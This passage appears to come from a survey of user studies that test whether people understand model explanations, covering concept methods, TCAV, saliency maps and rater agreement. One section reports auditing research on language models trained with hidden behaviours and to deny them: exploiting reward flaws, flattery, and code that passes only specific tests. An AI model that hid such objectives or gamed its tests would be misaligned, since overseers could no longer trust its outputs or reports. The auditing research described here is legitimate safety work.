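In the first and third tasks, the model was wrong on half of the pictures.

*CRAFT* (2022) later applied the same test to two concept-based methods, Ghorbani and colleagues' method and CRAFT itself. CRAFT is the factorisation method that picked out hair in the grey-hair classifier. The table shows the average share of outputs that participants predicted correctly over the three rounds. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are two of the six attribution methods.

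| Seen during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Maps unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Ghorbani and colleagues' method | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT's result on huskies and wolves is the best evidence that a concept-based explanation can teach people what a model relies on. The model misclassified half of the pictures, so participants could not have reached 94% accuracy in predicting its output by naming the animal. The figures for people without explanations are the same as in the original study, which suggests that *CRAFT* reused the old control group, but it is hard to attribute a 32-point difference between the groups to that reuse.

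No attribution method clearly helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggested that this is because an attribution map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the ears are highlighted on both kinds of fox, people still don't know which feature of the ears matters. Concept-based explanations are meant to show this, but people who saw them predicted fewer outputs correctly than people who saw no explanation. The lack of this information therefore can't be the whole problem, unless the two concept-based methods found the wrong concepts.

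Colin and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the highlighted pixels. Maps that scored better on this test did not help people more, and if anything helped slightly less. The comparison covers only six methods on three tasks, and deletion tests have their own faults, but it suggests that a good deletion score does not predict whether people will learn from an explanation.

### How many concepts people can use

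A faithful explanation might not help if it is too long. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of a complete list of a network's weights, which contains everything needed to predict its outputs, but nobody could use it. Concept-based explanations can have the same problem even when they are much shorter.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this with 125 people recruited online. The model classified photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and ice rinks. For each class, the explanation was a weighted sum of concepts such as "bed" and "lamp", with weights chosen to match the model's outputs. Participants in three groups saw a photograph and marked which concepts were present. The screen immediately updated the scores for four classes, and they then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten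 example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column is the share of pictures for which the concepts people marked gave the model's class the highest score. The researchers used only pictures for which the explanation gives the right class if every concept is marked correctly, so all the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that were not there. The experiment could not have exposed a bad explanation, because it left out every picture on which the explanation failed.

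People spent more time in total on longer explanations but less on each concept, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. That may be why they overlooked more of the concepts in longer explanations. Accuracy hardly changed, though. The small advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 30 people and individuals differed widely.

Participants then saw how often explanations of each length matched the model, and chose how many concepts they would like an explanation to have. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64, the largest number on offer. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the upper limit is 32. This limit reflects people's preferences rather than their ability, because nobody attempted the prediction task with more than 32 concepts. People already missed more than a quarter of the concepts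 when there were 8.

Existing methods often exceed any of these numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention one method that uses 660 concepts and another, a bottleneck model for birds, that uses 112. Researchers can shorten the list, as Gong and colleagues did when they showed volunteers three concepts out of hundreds, but then readers learn nothing about the concepts left out.

The right length for an explanation also depends on how much time the user has. In simulations with artificial users, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that faithful and sparse explanations were equally good for forward simulation without time pressure, but sparse ones were best under time pressure. A doctor in a hurry and an engineer with plenty of time might therefore get different results from the same explanation, even though its faithfulness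 is unchanged.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original forward test shows people the explanation of the output they are trying to predict. This makes the test trivial for many methods. LIME, for example, displays an estimate of the model's output along with its weights, so participants only have to read the estimate.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) has this problem. It introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that computes each class score as a weighted sum of 20 concepts. In the forward simulation experiment, 24 people first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles themselves, then predicted the model's outputs with an explanation in view. Their accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% for beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% for news articles.

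The researchers chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time, so someone who always gave the true label would have matched the model on at most 90% of the beer reviews. To reach 98.3%, participants must have recognised most of the model's mistakes from the explanations. The screen showed how much each concept contributed to each class, and in this model those contributions determine the output. Participants could therefore find the answer by comparing the totals, without understanding any of the concepts.

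The same experiment gives another reason not to rely on what people report. On beer reviews, explanations from all four methods made people more accurate but less confident than they were without explanations.

Even a faithful explanation can give away the answer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about documents by drawing a box on the page and reading the answer from inside it. The explanation is faithful in that the box limits what the model can read. The 17 human evaluators could recover correct answers from the explanations alone, but this doesn't show that they knew why the model put the box there.

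Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues, and Poché and colleagues all avoid this by hiding explanations during the forward test. However, participants then have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's students found difficult. Colin and colleagues remove much of this burden by letting people look back at the training examples.

Hiding the explanations also changes what the test measures. Participants have to infer a general rule from explanations of other inputs, but many explanations are meant to account for only one output. A person might fully understand why the model rejected one loan application and still be unable to predict its decision on the next. This may be why similar examples helped Hase and Bansal's students on the counterfactual test, where they could see the explanation of the original output, but not on the forward test. An explanation of the original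 input does not usually reveal the output for an edited one, so counterfactual simulation is the better test for explanations of single outputs.

### Matching concepts is a different test

Some recent studies test people and report a "prediction accuracy", but the participants are not predicting the model's output. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) is one example. It introduces HU-MCD, which came second in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison. HU-MCD uses a separate segmentation model to divide pictures into meaningful regions, then groups regions with similar activations into concepts.

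The 41 participants matched a highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts from the same class, as in Elisha and colleagues' study. Here, ten example segments represented each concept. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Regions matched to the right concept | Concepts people recognised | Recognised and given a unique description |
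|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% |
| Ghorbani and colleagues' method | 43% | 46% | 38% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% |

In the test, participants recognised half of MCD's concepts but often could not tell them apart, because several concepts for the same class looked alike. Ratings might miss this problem, since asking people only whether each concept made sense would have put MCD slightly ahead of Ghorbani and colleagues' method. MCD also did badly in Elisha and colleagues' matching test.

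But participants never had to predict the network's answer, and concepts can be easy to match without influencing that answer. Grobrügge and colleagues checked that influence separately, with deletion and insertion tests.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Someone who has misunderstood the model can still get full marks on a well-designed forward test. In the zebra example, balancing the pictures separated people who looked for grass from people who looked for stripes, because the model makes its mistakes on pictures where grass and stripes do not go together. But pictures with grass usually also show the sky, and pictures of stables show neither. A participant who believed that the model relied on the sky would therefore also score 100%.

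The same doubt applies to the example of the huskies and wolves. Participants who learned that a snowy background leads to a certain output could predict the model very well, but their answers would not show whether the model responds to snow or to large white areas. This difference is important to someone who wants to know which concept drives the output, though not to someone who only wants to know whether the background matters.

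Participants can also learn to predict what the explanation implies instead of what the model does. *Rules or Weights?* distinguishes between a user's agreement with the model's output and agreement with the output that the explanation implies. If there are only two possible outputs and the explanation implies the wrong one in 20 of 100 cases, a participant who understands it perfectly will get those 20 wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which tests people on 20 decisions after 20 training trials, notes that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether people understood a poor explanation well or failed to understand a good one.

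Counterfactual simulation can show whether a person thinks the model relies on the grass or the sky. If an experimenter replaces the grass with sand and leaves the sky alone, someone who thinks the model relies on the sky will wrongly predict "zebra". The edits have to separate the concepts that people might confuse, so the experimenter has to think of those concepts first. Hase and Bansal used an algorithm to generate their edits, and the edited film reviews often used words that no reviewer would choose.

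Recent work has applied counterfactual simulation mainly to explanations that language models write. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare a model's own account of its reasons with written descriptions of which parts of the input mattered. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has users make predictions before and after they see the explanations, as Hase and Bansal did.

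Explanations in ordinary language raise another difficulty, because people disagree about what they imply. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that compares two animals' lifespans to explain whether one can outlive the other. Some annotators thought this explanation also settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Others thought it did not, because it never mentioned the lifespan of turtles or sharks. The study therefore asked annotators whether the explanation logically implies an answer, and measured accuracy only on questions where it does. An explanation that covers very few cases can still get high accuracy under that rule, so the study measured generality separately. Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by making people predict every item.

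People can more easily agree on what would count as removing a concept such as "grass". Even so, *CRAFT*, the ECO-Concept study, and Ramaswamy and colleagues all used forward tests, and none asked participants what the model would do if one concept changed and everything else stayed the same.

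## Whether people find the real causes when the answer is known

People can predict a model's outputs correctly while misunderstanding why it produces them. A known-answer study tests their understanding by asking which concepts the model relies on and checking their answers against its known dependence on each concept. Usually, the experimenter has created that dependence during training and then measured it.

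### Captions in photographs

Kim and colleagues ran an early study of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption at the bottom of each, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different amounts of noise in the captions. At 30% noise, for example, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the object's name. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, from the word "cab" or from both.

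The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to estimate whether it used the picture or the caption. If its accuracy stayed high, they concluded that it relied on the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, this varied by network, and the TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" followed the same pattern.

The researchers then recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them saliency maps, a kind of attribution map, but not TCAV scores. The maps were made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks about one network. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, then used ten-point scales to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model and a five-point scale to rate their own confidence.

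The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or favoured the wrong one. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right, so keeping only the confident answers would not have improved the results.

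The answer key has a weakness, though, because high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but not that the caption has no influence. A network might recognise a cab from the picture alone and still answer "cucumber" when that word appears under the cab. Swapping the captions would have tested this. Another result doesn't depend on the key. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right concept, the other kind did not. Both kinds described the same network, so at least one must have misled people.

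Yeh and colleagues later described this experiment as a direct comparison of saliency maps and TCAV scores. According to their chapter, only 52% of users identified what the model depended on from saliency maps, but users were "almost always" right when they saw TCAV scores. The original paper reports that the TCAV results were correct, but it does not report showing TCAV scores to any participants.

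The two accounts also describe the models differently. In the chapter, one model depended on the text and one on the image, whereas in the original both networks relied on the picture for cabs. The 52% in the original is a share of judgements, not of users. Kim is an author of both publications and may have known of unpublished results, but the chapter gives no sample size or exact accuracy for a TCAV group. It would not be surprising if people did well with TCAV scores, since someone who sees a high score for "picture" and a low one for "caption" only has to pick the larger number. The result would therefore mostly measure whether the scores were right.

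### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, showed people a concept-based explanation. They wanted a task that people could learn in minutes but could not solve from prior knowledge, so they invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other pair is usually moved inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. In a narrow middle range, the legs could belong to either animal.

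The researchers planted two biases in the training pictures:

- **Colour.** Where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Colour therefore helped a model classify the difficult pictures. For clear leg positions, the colours gradually became evenly distributed.
- **Shape.** Most clear Peekies had cube-like blocks and most clear Stretchies had rounded ones. Where the legs were ambiguous, shape was random, so it added nothing to what the legs already showed.

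The background colour and the animal's posture had no connection to the class. A network trained on these pictures classified 96.7% of new ones correctly.

A network may not use a bias planted in the data, so Sixt and colleagues compared pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute. They recorded how often the change flipped the predicted animal and how far it moved the network's score, which is positive for one animal and negative for the other. They also fitted a straight line predicting the change in score from the change in the attribute. Its R² is the share of the variation in score changes that the line accounts for. R² is close to 1 if making an animal redder always moves the score towards Stretchy by a proportional amount, and close to 0 if turning the animal raises the score in one picture and lowers it in the next.

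| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Blocks' shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation to the side (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

The answer key counts legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. This classification depends on R². Rotating or bending the animal flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, and moved the score slightly more. Posture therefore drives the output if any change counts, though not in a consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong by the key but had not necessarily misunderstood the network.

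### Who took part and what they saw

In a first study, the researchers showed 50 people only example pictures sorted by the network's output, to check that the task left room for improvement. Of the 43 whose answers they kept, 86% recognised that the legs mattered but only 49% recognised that colour did.

The main study had 240 participants, divided at random into three groups of 80. Every group saw a grid of 50 pictures:

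- The baseline group saw random examples in five columns, from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies. *Two4Two*, an earlier paper on the picture generator from 2021, used the same kind of baseline because previous studies had found that people rely mostly on a model's predictions when they reason about it.
- The counterfactual group saw altered pictures. The network was invertible, which means that one can turn its activations back into a picture. The researchers moved the activations step by step in the direction that changes the score and displayed the results in a row.
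- The concepts group saw five concepts that matrix factorisation had found in the network's activations. Example pictures represented each concept, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

The participants were fluent in English, and the researchers sought people with academic degrees. Participants watched three tutorial videos and took comprehension tests, and anyone who failed a test twice had to leave. They earned a bonus of £0.40 for each correct answer. Automatic checks excluded 145 people, and the researchers recruited replacements until they had 240 complete responses. Two annotators then read the written answers and removed 48 more participants for copied text or serious misunderstandings.

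After this screening, carelessness is unlikely to explain the results. But the last step removed 21 people from the concepts group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 9 from the baseline group. If the concepts caused some of the misunderstandings, removing those people would have made the concepts look better than they were.

Participants then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system and gave a written reason. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

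| Attribute | Correct answer | Examples (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Blocks' shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

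The paper's text gives 31.7% for the concepts group, but the five attributes average 32.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and marking everything "relevant" would give 60%.

Sixt and colleagues preregistered the predictions that concepts would do worse than the examples and that counterfactuals would do better. The results clearly confirmed the first prediction but not the second, as the overall advantage of the counterfactuals was well within chance. In an analysis they had not preregistered, counterfactuals helped people recognise the role of the legs and the colour but made them worse at dismissing the background.

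People made errors about the background, which was irrelevant to the score, because altering the pictures along the direction that drives the score also changed the background slightly. It changed by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this change, 12 concluded that the background mattered. Some people recognised that the change was too small to matter, but others took any visible change as evidence.

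### Why the concepts did worse than guessing

Participants who learned nothing from the concepts should have scored around 50%. The concepts group did much worse because its members systematically accepted irrelevant attributes more often than relevant ones. About 81% called the background relevant and 68% said the same of posture, though neither was. Only 46% correctly called the legs relevant, and only 32% chose colour or shape.

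Participants' written reasons show why they missed the real causes. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One person wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and part of the spine, but it had highlighted at least the whole animal in every picture. This reasonable way of reading a highlight led to the wrong answer about the attribute that mattered most.

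Colour and shape are also hard to tell apart because they occupy the same pixels. If an animal's body is highlighted, the network could be using its colour, the shape of its blocks or the way it is turned, and one participant listed these same possibilities. Sixt and colleagues gave the animals overlapping attributes to challenge explanations of this kind. Twenty people in the concepts group tried counting how often they saw evidence for a feature, but counting doesn't help if the evidence is ambiguous every time.

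Some participants in all three groups also wrongly assumed that a relevant attribute would separate the animals perfectly, so they dismissed colour when they saw blue animals of both kinds. People who thought in terms of probabilities did better. One noted that Peekies were more likely to be blue, so the system might recognise them more easily by colour.

The written reasons explain less well why so many people accepted the background. The highlights came from a grid of only eight by eight squares, so they may have covered some of the animal's surroundings as well as the animal. But the participant who listed colour, shape and rotation had noticed rows where the background was not highlighted, and a group that mostly reasoned this way would have got the background right. The reversal is consistent enough that a replication should check the scoring as well as the explanations.

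### Did the people fail, or the explanation?

The other two groups received the same training and answered the same questions as the concept group, and they were right more than 80% of the time. This shows that people like these can identify what a network relies on, so the poor result for concepts must be due at least partly to what the concept group saw.

The concepts were only weakly related to the network's output. The researchers extracted ten and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the score. Even these had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 (an R² of 4% to 12% each). The five together might account for more, but participants had no information about how to combine them. The researchers considered labelling the concepts "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" but decided against it because the "more Peeky" examples would have included Stretchies.

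So even someone who interpreted these concepts perfectly might not have found the answer in them. The concepts came from an adaptation of ICE, one of the factorisation methods that reproduced class scores poorly in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison. The study is therefore good evidence against showing people weak concepts as highlighted regions, but weaker evidence about whether people could use accurate concepts.

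People still contributed to the failure by drawing definite and mostly wrong conclusions from an explanation that contained little information. The forced choice between "relevant" and "irrelevant" may have encouraged this, since nobody could answer that the concepts were inconclusive.

### A border that people could recognise

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports a much better result. Its method, concept relevance propagation, traces an output back through the network and shows how much each channel contributed and where in the picture. It also displays example images in which the channel was important to the model, so people can see what the channel responds to.

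For the user study, the researchers trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for both and had to say whether the border had affected each model's prediction. The pictures for both models had the border, so someone who judged by the picture alone would have given the same answer for both and been right half the time.

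| Explanation | Said yes when the border mattered | Said no when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

This is clear evidence that people can judge whether a concept affected an output if the explanation gives them the information they need. Two features made the task easier than the one with the invented animals. The border did not overlap the object in the picture, so a highlight on the border had only one obvious meaning. Participants also had to consider only one possible cause, which the researchers named for them.

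Even so, people wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. With every method, they were better at detecting an influence than at ruling one out. Asking people about a single possible cause probably encourages them to blame it.

Participants' impressions were a poor guide to which explanation worked. Those who saw integrated gradients did no better than guessing but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, slightly above the 76% for concept relevance propagation. Integrated gradients also got one of the two highest clarity ratings, while concept relevance propagation got the lowest. Judging the explanations by clarity ratings alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion.

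### When nobody names the suspect

An engineer checking a new model usually has no list of five attributes, let alone a single border to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations still help in that situation, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a signal to the training pictures of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

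A model's spurious score measures how much it depends on the signal. The score is the probability that adding the signal to a picture without it moves the picture into the chosen class, among pictures the model had assigned to other classes. If adding the tag moved 90 of 100 such pictures into the class, the score would be 0.9. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and models that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

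TCAV correctly showed that a model relied on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. It struggled to detect reliance on the blur, even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist or finger joints, a model that used the tag had scores statistically indistinguishable from a normal model's. An analyst who didn't think to test for the tag would therefore find nothing wrong. TCAV had one advantage over saliency maps, which tended to highlight the tag even in models that ignored it.

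Automatic discovery does not reliably solve this problem, because people can't recognise a concept that the method never isolates for them to see. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step of Ghorbani and colleagues' method, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

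| What participants saw | Not warned: normal model | Not warned: spurious model | Warned: normal model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only TCAV was effective, and only when people knew about a visible signal, because participants rejected the spurious model only in that condition. The medians support a slightly more favourable reading. With TCAV, the spurious model's median rating was one point lower than the normal model's, whether or not participants had been warned. The warning lowered the ratings of both models, which took the spurious one below the midpoint of 3. Participants who were not warned may have been somewhat suspicious of the spurious model, but not enough to reject it.

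A recommendation also only partly shows what someone thinks drives a model's outputs. In Sixt and colleagues' pilot studies, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Someone who recommended a dog classifier might have noticed the tag and decided that it did little harm. Asking people to write down what they thought the model relied on would have separated those who missed the tag from those who tolerated it.

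### Searching a language model for a planted behaviour

In contests with language models, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it, and auditors who don't know the behaviour try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier contest by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) in which four teams of people examined a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and three of the teams discovered this.

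That result shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but three successes out of four aren't enough to measure how much any one tool contributed. Measuring that takes many searches with and without the tool, and people can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. Their results show what internal features add to the agent's search, and are only indirect evidence of what people can do with those features.

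Researchers made 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

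With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It used another language model to write many different openings, had the audited model continue them as plain text, and showed the results to the agent. Sparse-autoencoder features provided little benefit on any type of model.

The features did make a large difference in one case. For one of the models that were unusually sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 searches with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent did even better without features, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches with either of two tools that only sampled more of the model's text.

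In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the specific tests. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was an excellent clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Adebayo and colleagues' participants were in a similar position when nobody told them what to look for.

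People and stronger agents might make better use of the features than this agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of interface to matter less as agents improve. The contest also favours tools that work through conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a study of models with planted clinical biases, found that audits without internal tools were more successful on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Features would therefore be most valuable for models that rarely state their bias.

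Finding the behaviour is also easier than finding its cause. An auditor who notices that a model flatters everyone wins the contest without identifying any internal concept that causes the flattery. To test whether auditors can find the cause, researchers would have to measure which features drive the behaviour and then ask auditors to pick them out.

### Which sentence influenced which

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's chain of thought led to which. They asked people directly about causes, but the causes were steps in a text instead of internal concepts. They used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 simple arithmetic problems.

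To create the answer key, the researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most likely continuation, so random variation could not affect the result. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence if the rating was 2 or lower and as no influence if it was 8 or higher, and they discarded the cases in between.

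Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were removed. Exactly one was correct, and a hint showed how the new target would begin. On average, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

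Agreement between people was not a reliable guide either. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to the results section. The second figure must be correct, because 40% of 25 is 10 questions and 42% would be 10.5. Random guessing would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time. The majority answers may therefore reflect some real knowledge, but 15 of the 25 were wrong.

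The average combines very different results for the two models. People were right 37.8% of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and only 20.9% of the time about Qwen-3. The DeepSeek-R1 result is well above guessing, so the failure was less universal than Levy and colleagues suggest. But each model had only about 25 questions, and adding more participants would not make those questions more representative. The difference could come from the models or from the particular sentences.

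#### The sprint example

One of the study's examples raises a more basic doubt about what the answer key measures. In the problem, James runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The model first restates this, then writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" and two more sentences before the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters."

According to the key, the target depends on the remark about going step by step. Without that remark, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably choose the sentence that first gives the length of the sprints, 60 metres, but deleting it has no such effect, presumably because the model can still read the number in the original problem.

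As the key indicates, the remark influenced what the model wrote next. It affected whether the model stated a fact or announced a plan at that point, but there is no reason to think it affected the length of the sprints or the final answer. A reader who wants to know where the 60 metres came from is asking a different question. The instructions defined the task in terms of deletion, so participants were not misled about the question, but they may still have looked for the source of the information, as people usually do when they follow an argument.

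Always choosing the most likely continuation can also exaggerate small influences. If the model gives one opening a probability of 51% and another 49%, deleting a filler sentence might shift these to 49% and 51%, which would change the whole target sentence even though the probabilities barely changed. Deletion also misses an influence when the same information is available elsewhere, just as removing grass had no effect on the classifier that could use a mane instead.

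The study is therefore good evidence that people cannot predict how a deletion will change the next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. A more direct test of their understanding would count a sentence as influential only if changing it altered a number or conclusion later in the text.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about answer keys based on editing text. It compared such edits with interventions on the model's internal representations of the same steps. At the layer where it matched the two tests item by item, text edits made steps appear influential 11.4 percentage points more often than internal interventions did. The gap was largest, at 20.2 points, on the easiest problems. Levy and colleagues also used easy problems, but they deleted whole sentences and used different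 models, so the size of the error may not carry over to their study.

Other research suggests that readers would struggle even with a better answer key. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured the importance of reasoning steps in a different way and tried to infer it from the text alone. This worked reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong but hardly at all when it was right. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that a model's activations contain more information than its words about which steps matter. Their probes could identify important steps before the model had written the later ones. People who see only the text lack that information.

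## Whether the judgements are reliable enough to use

Levy and colleagues had an answer key, so they knew that most of their participants' majority answers were wrong. Most human evaluations of concepts have no key. Their reliability depends on who gave the answers, which items they saw, and how the researchers combined conflicting votes.

### Who answers, and how researchers screen them

Studies of concepts recruit very different people, from the doctors in Furby and colleagues' skin study to the respondents in Gong and colleagues' internal survey. *C²R* (2026) recruited three people at a university, with high-school-level English, to check the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each made 450 judgements.

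Larger studies usually hire workers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people are paid to do short tasks. For *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each task showed 15 photographs and a phrase such as "ground beetle", and the worker selected the photographs that matched it. Workers earned $0.05 per task, or about $12 an hour based on the roughly 15 seconds a task took in the researchers' own tests.

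That pace allows one second per photograph. The instructions were to look up unfamiliar terms with an image search, but workers who do so earn much less per hour. A worker can have a high approval rate from earlier employers and still be unable to recognise a ground beetle.

Researchers also screen participants during a study, using comprehension tests to check that they understood the instructions and attention checks, which are questions with obvious answers that someone clicking at random will often get wrong. Both remove careless participants, but a careful participant can pass them and still be unable to do the task. Paying for correct answers, as Sixt and colleagues did, gives people a reason to try harder, but it requires an answer key.

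Excluding participants can also change the result, especially when it removes more people from one group than from another, as happened in Sixt and colleagues' study. Preregistration limits this problem by having researchers publish their predictions, exclusion rules and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't later pick whichever rule gives the most attractive result. Preregistration doesn't help if the question is the wrong one.

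### What kappa measures

Without an answer key, researchers usually report how often raters agree. The simple percentage can mislead, because two people who say yes to almost everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same rate of yes answers but gave them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at the level expected by chance, and negative when it is below that level.

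Suppose two raters judge whether 50 concepts are related to their inputs:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 46 | 2 |
| First rater: no | 2 | 0 |

The two raters agree on 46 of 50 items, so p_o is 0.92. Each says yes to 48 items, or 96%. By chance, both would say yes 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of the time and both would say no 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, so p_e is 0.9232. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04.

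If the raters had instead agreed on yes for 23 items and no for 23, with the same four disagreements, they would still have agreed on 92% of the items, but p_e would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

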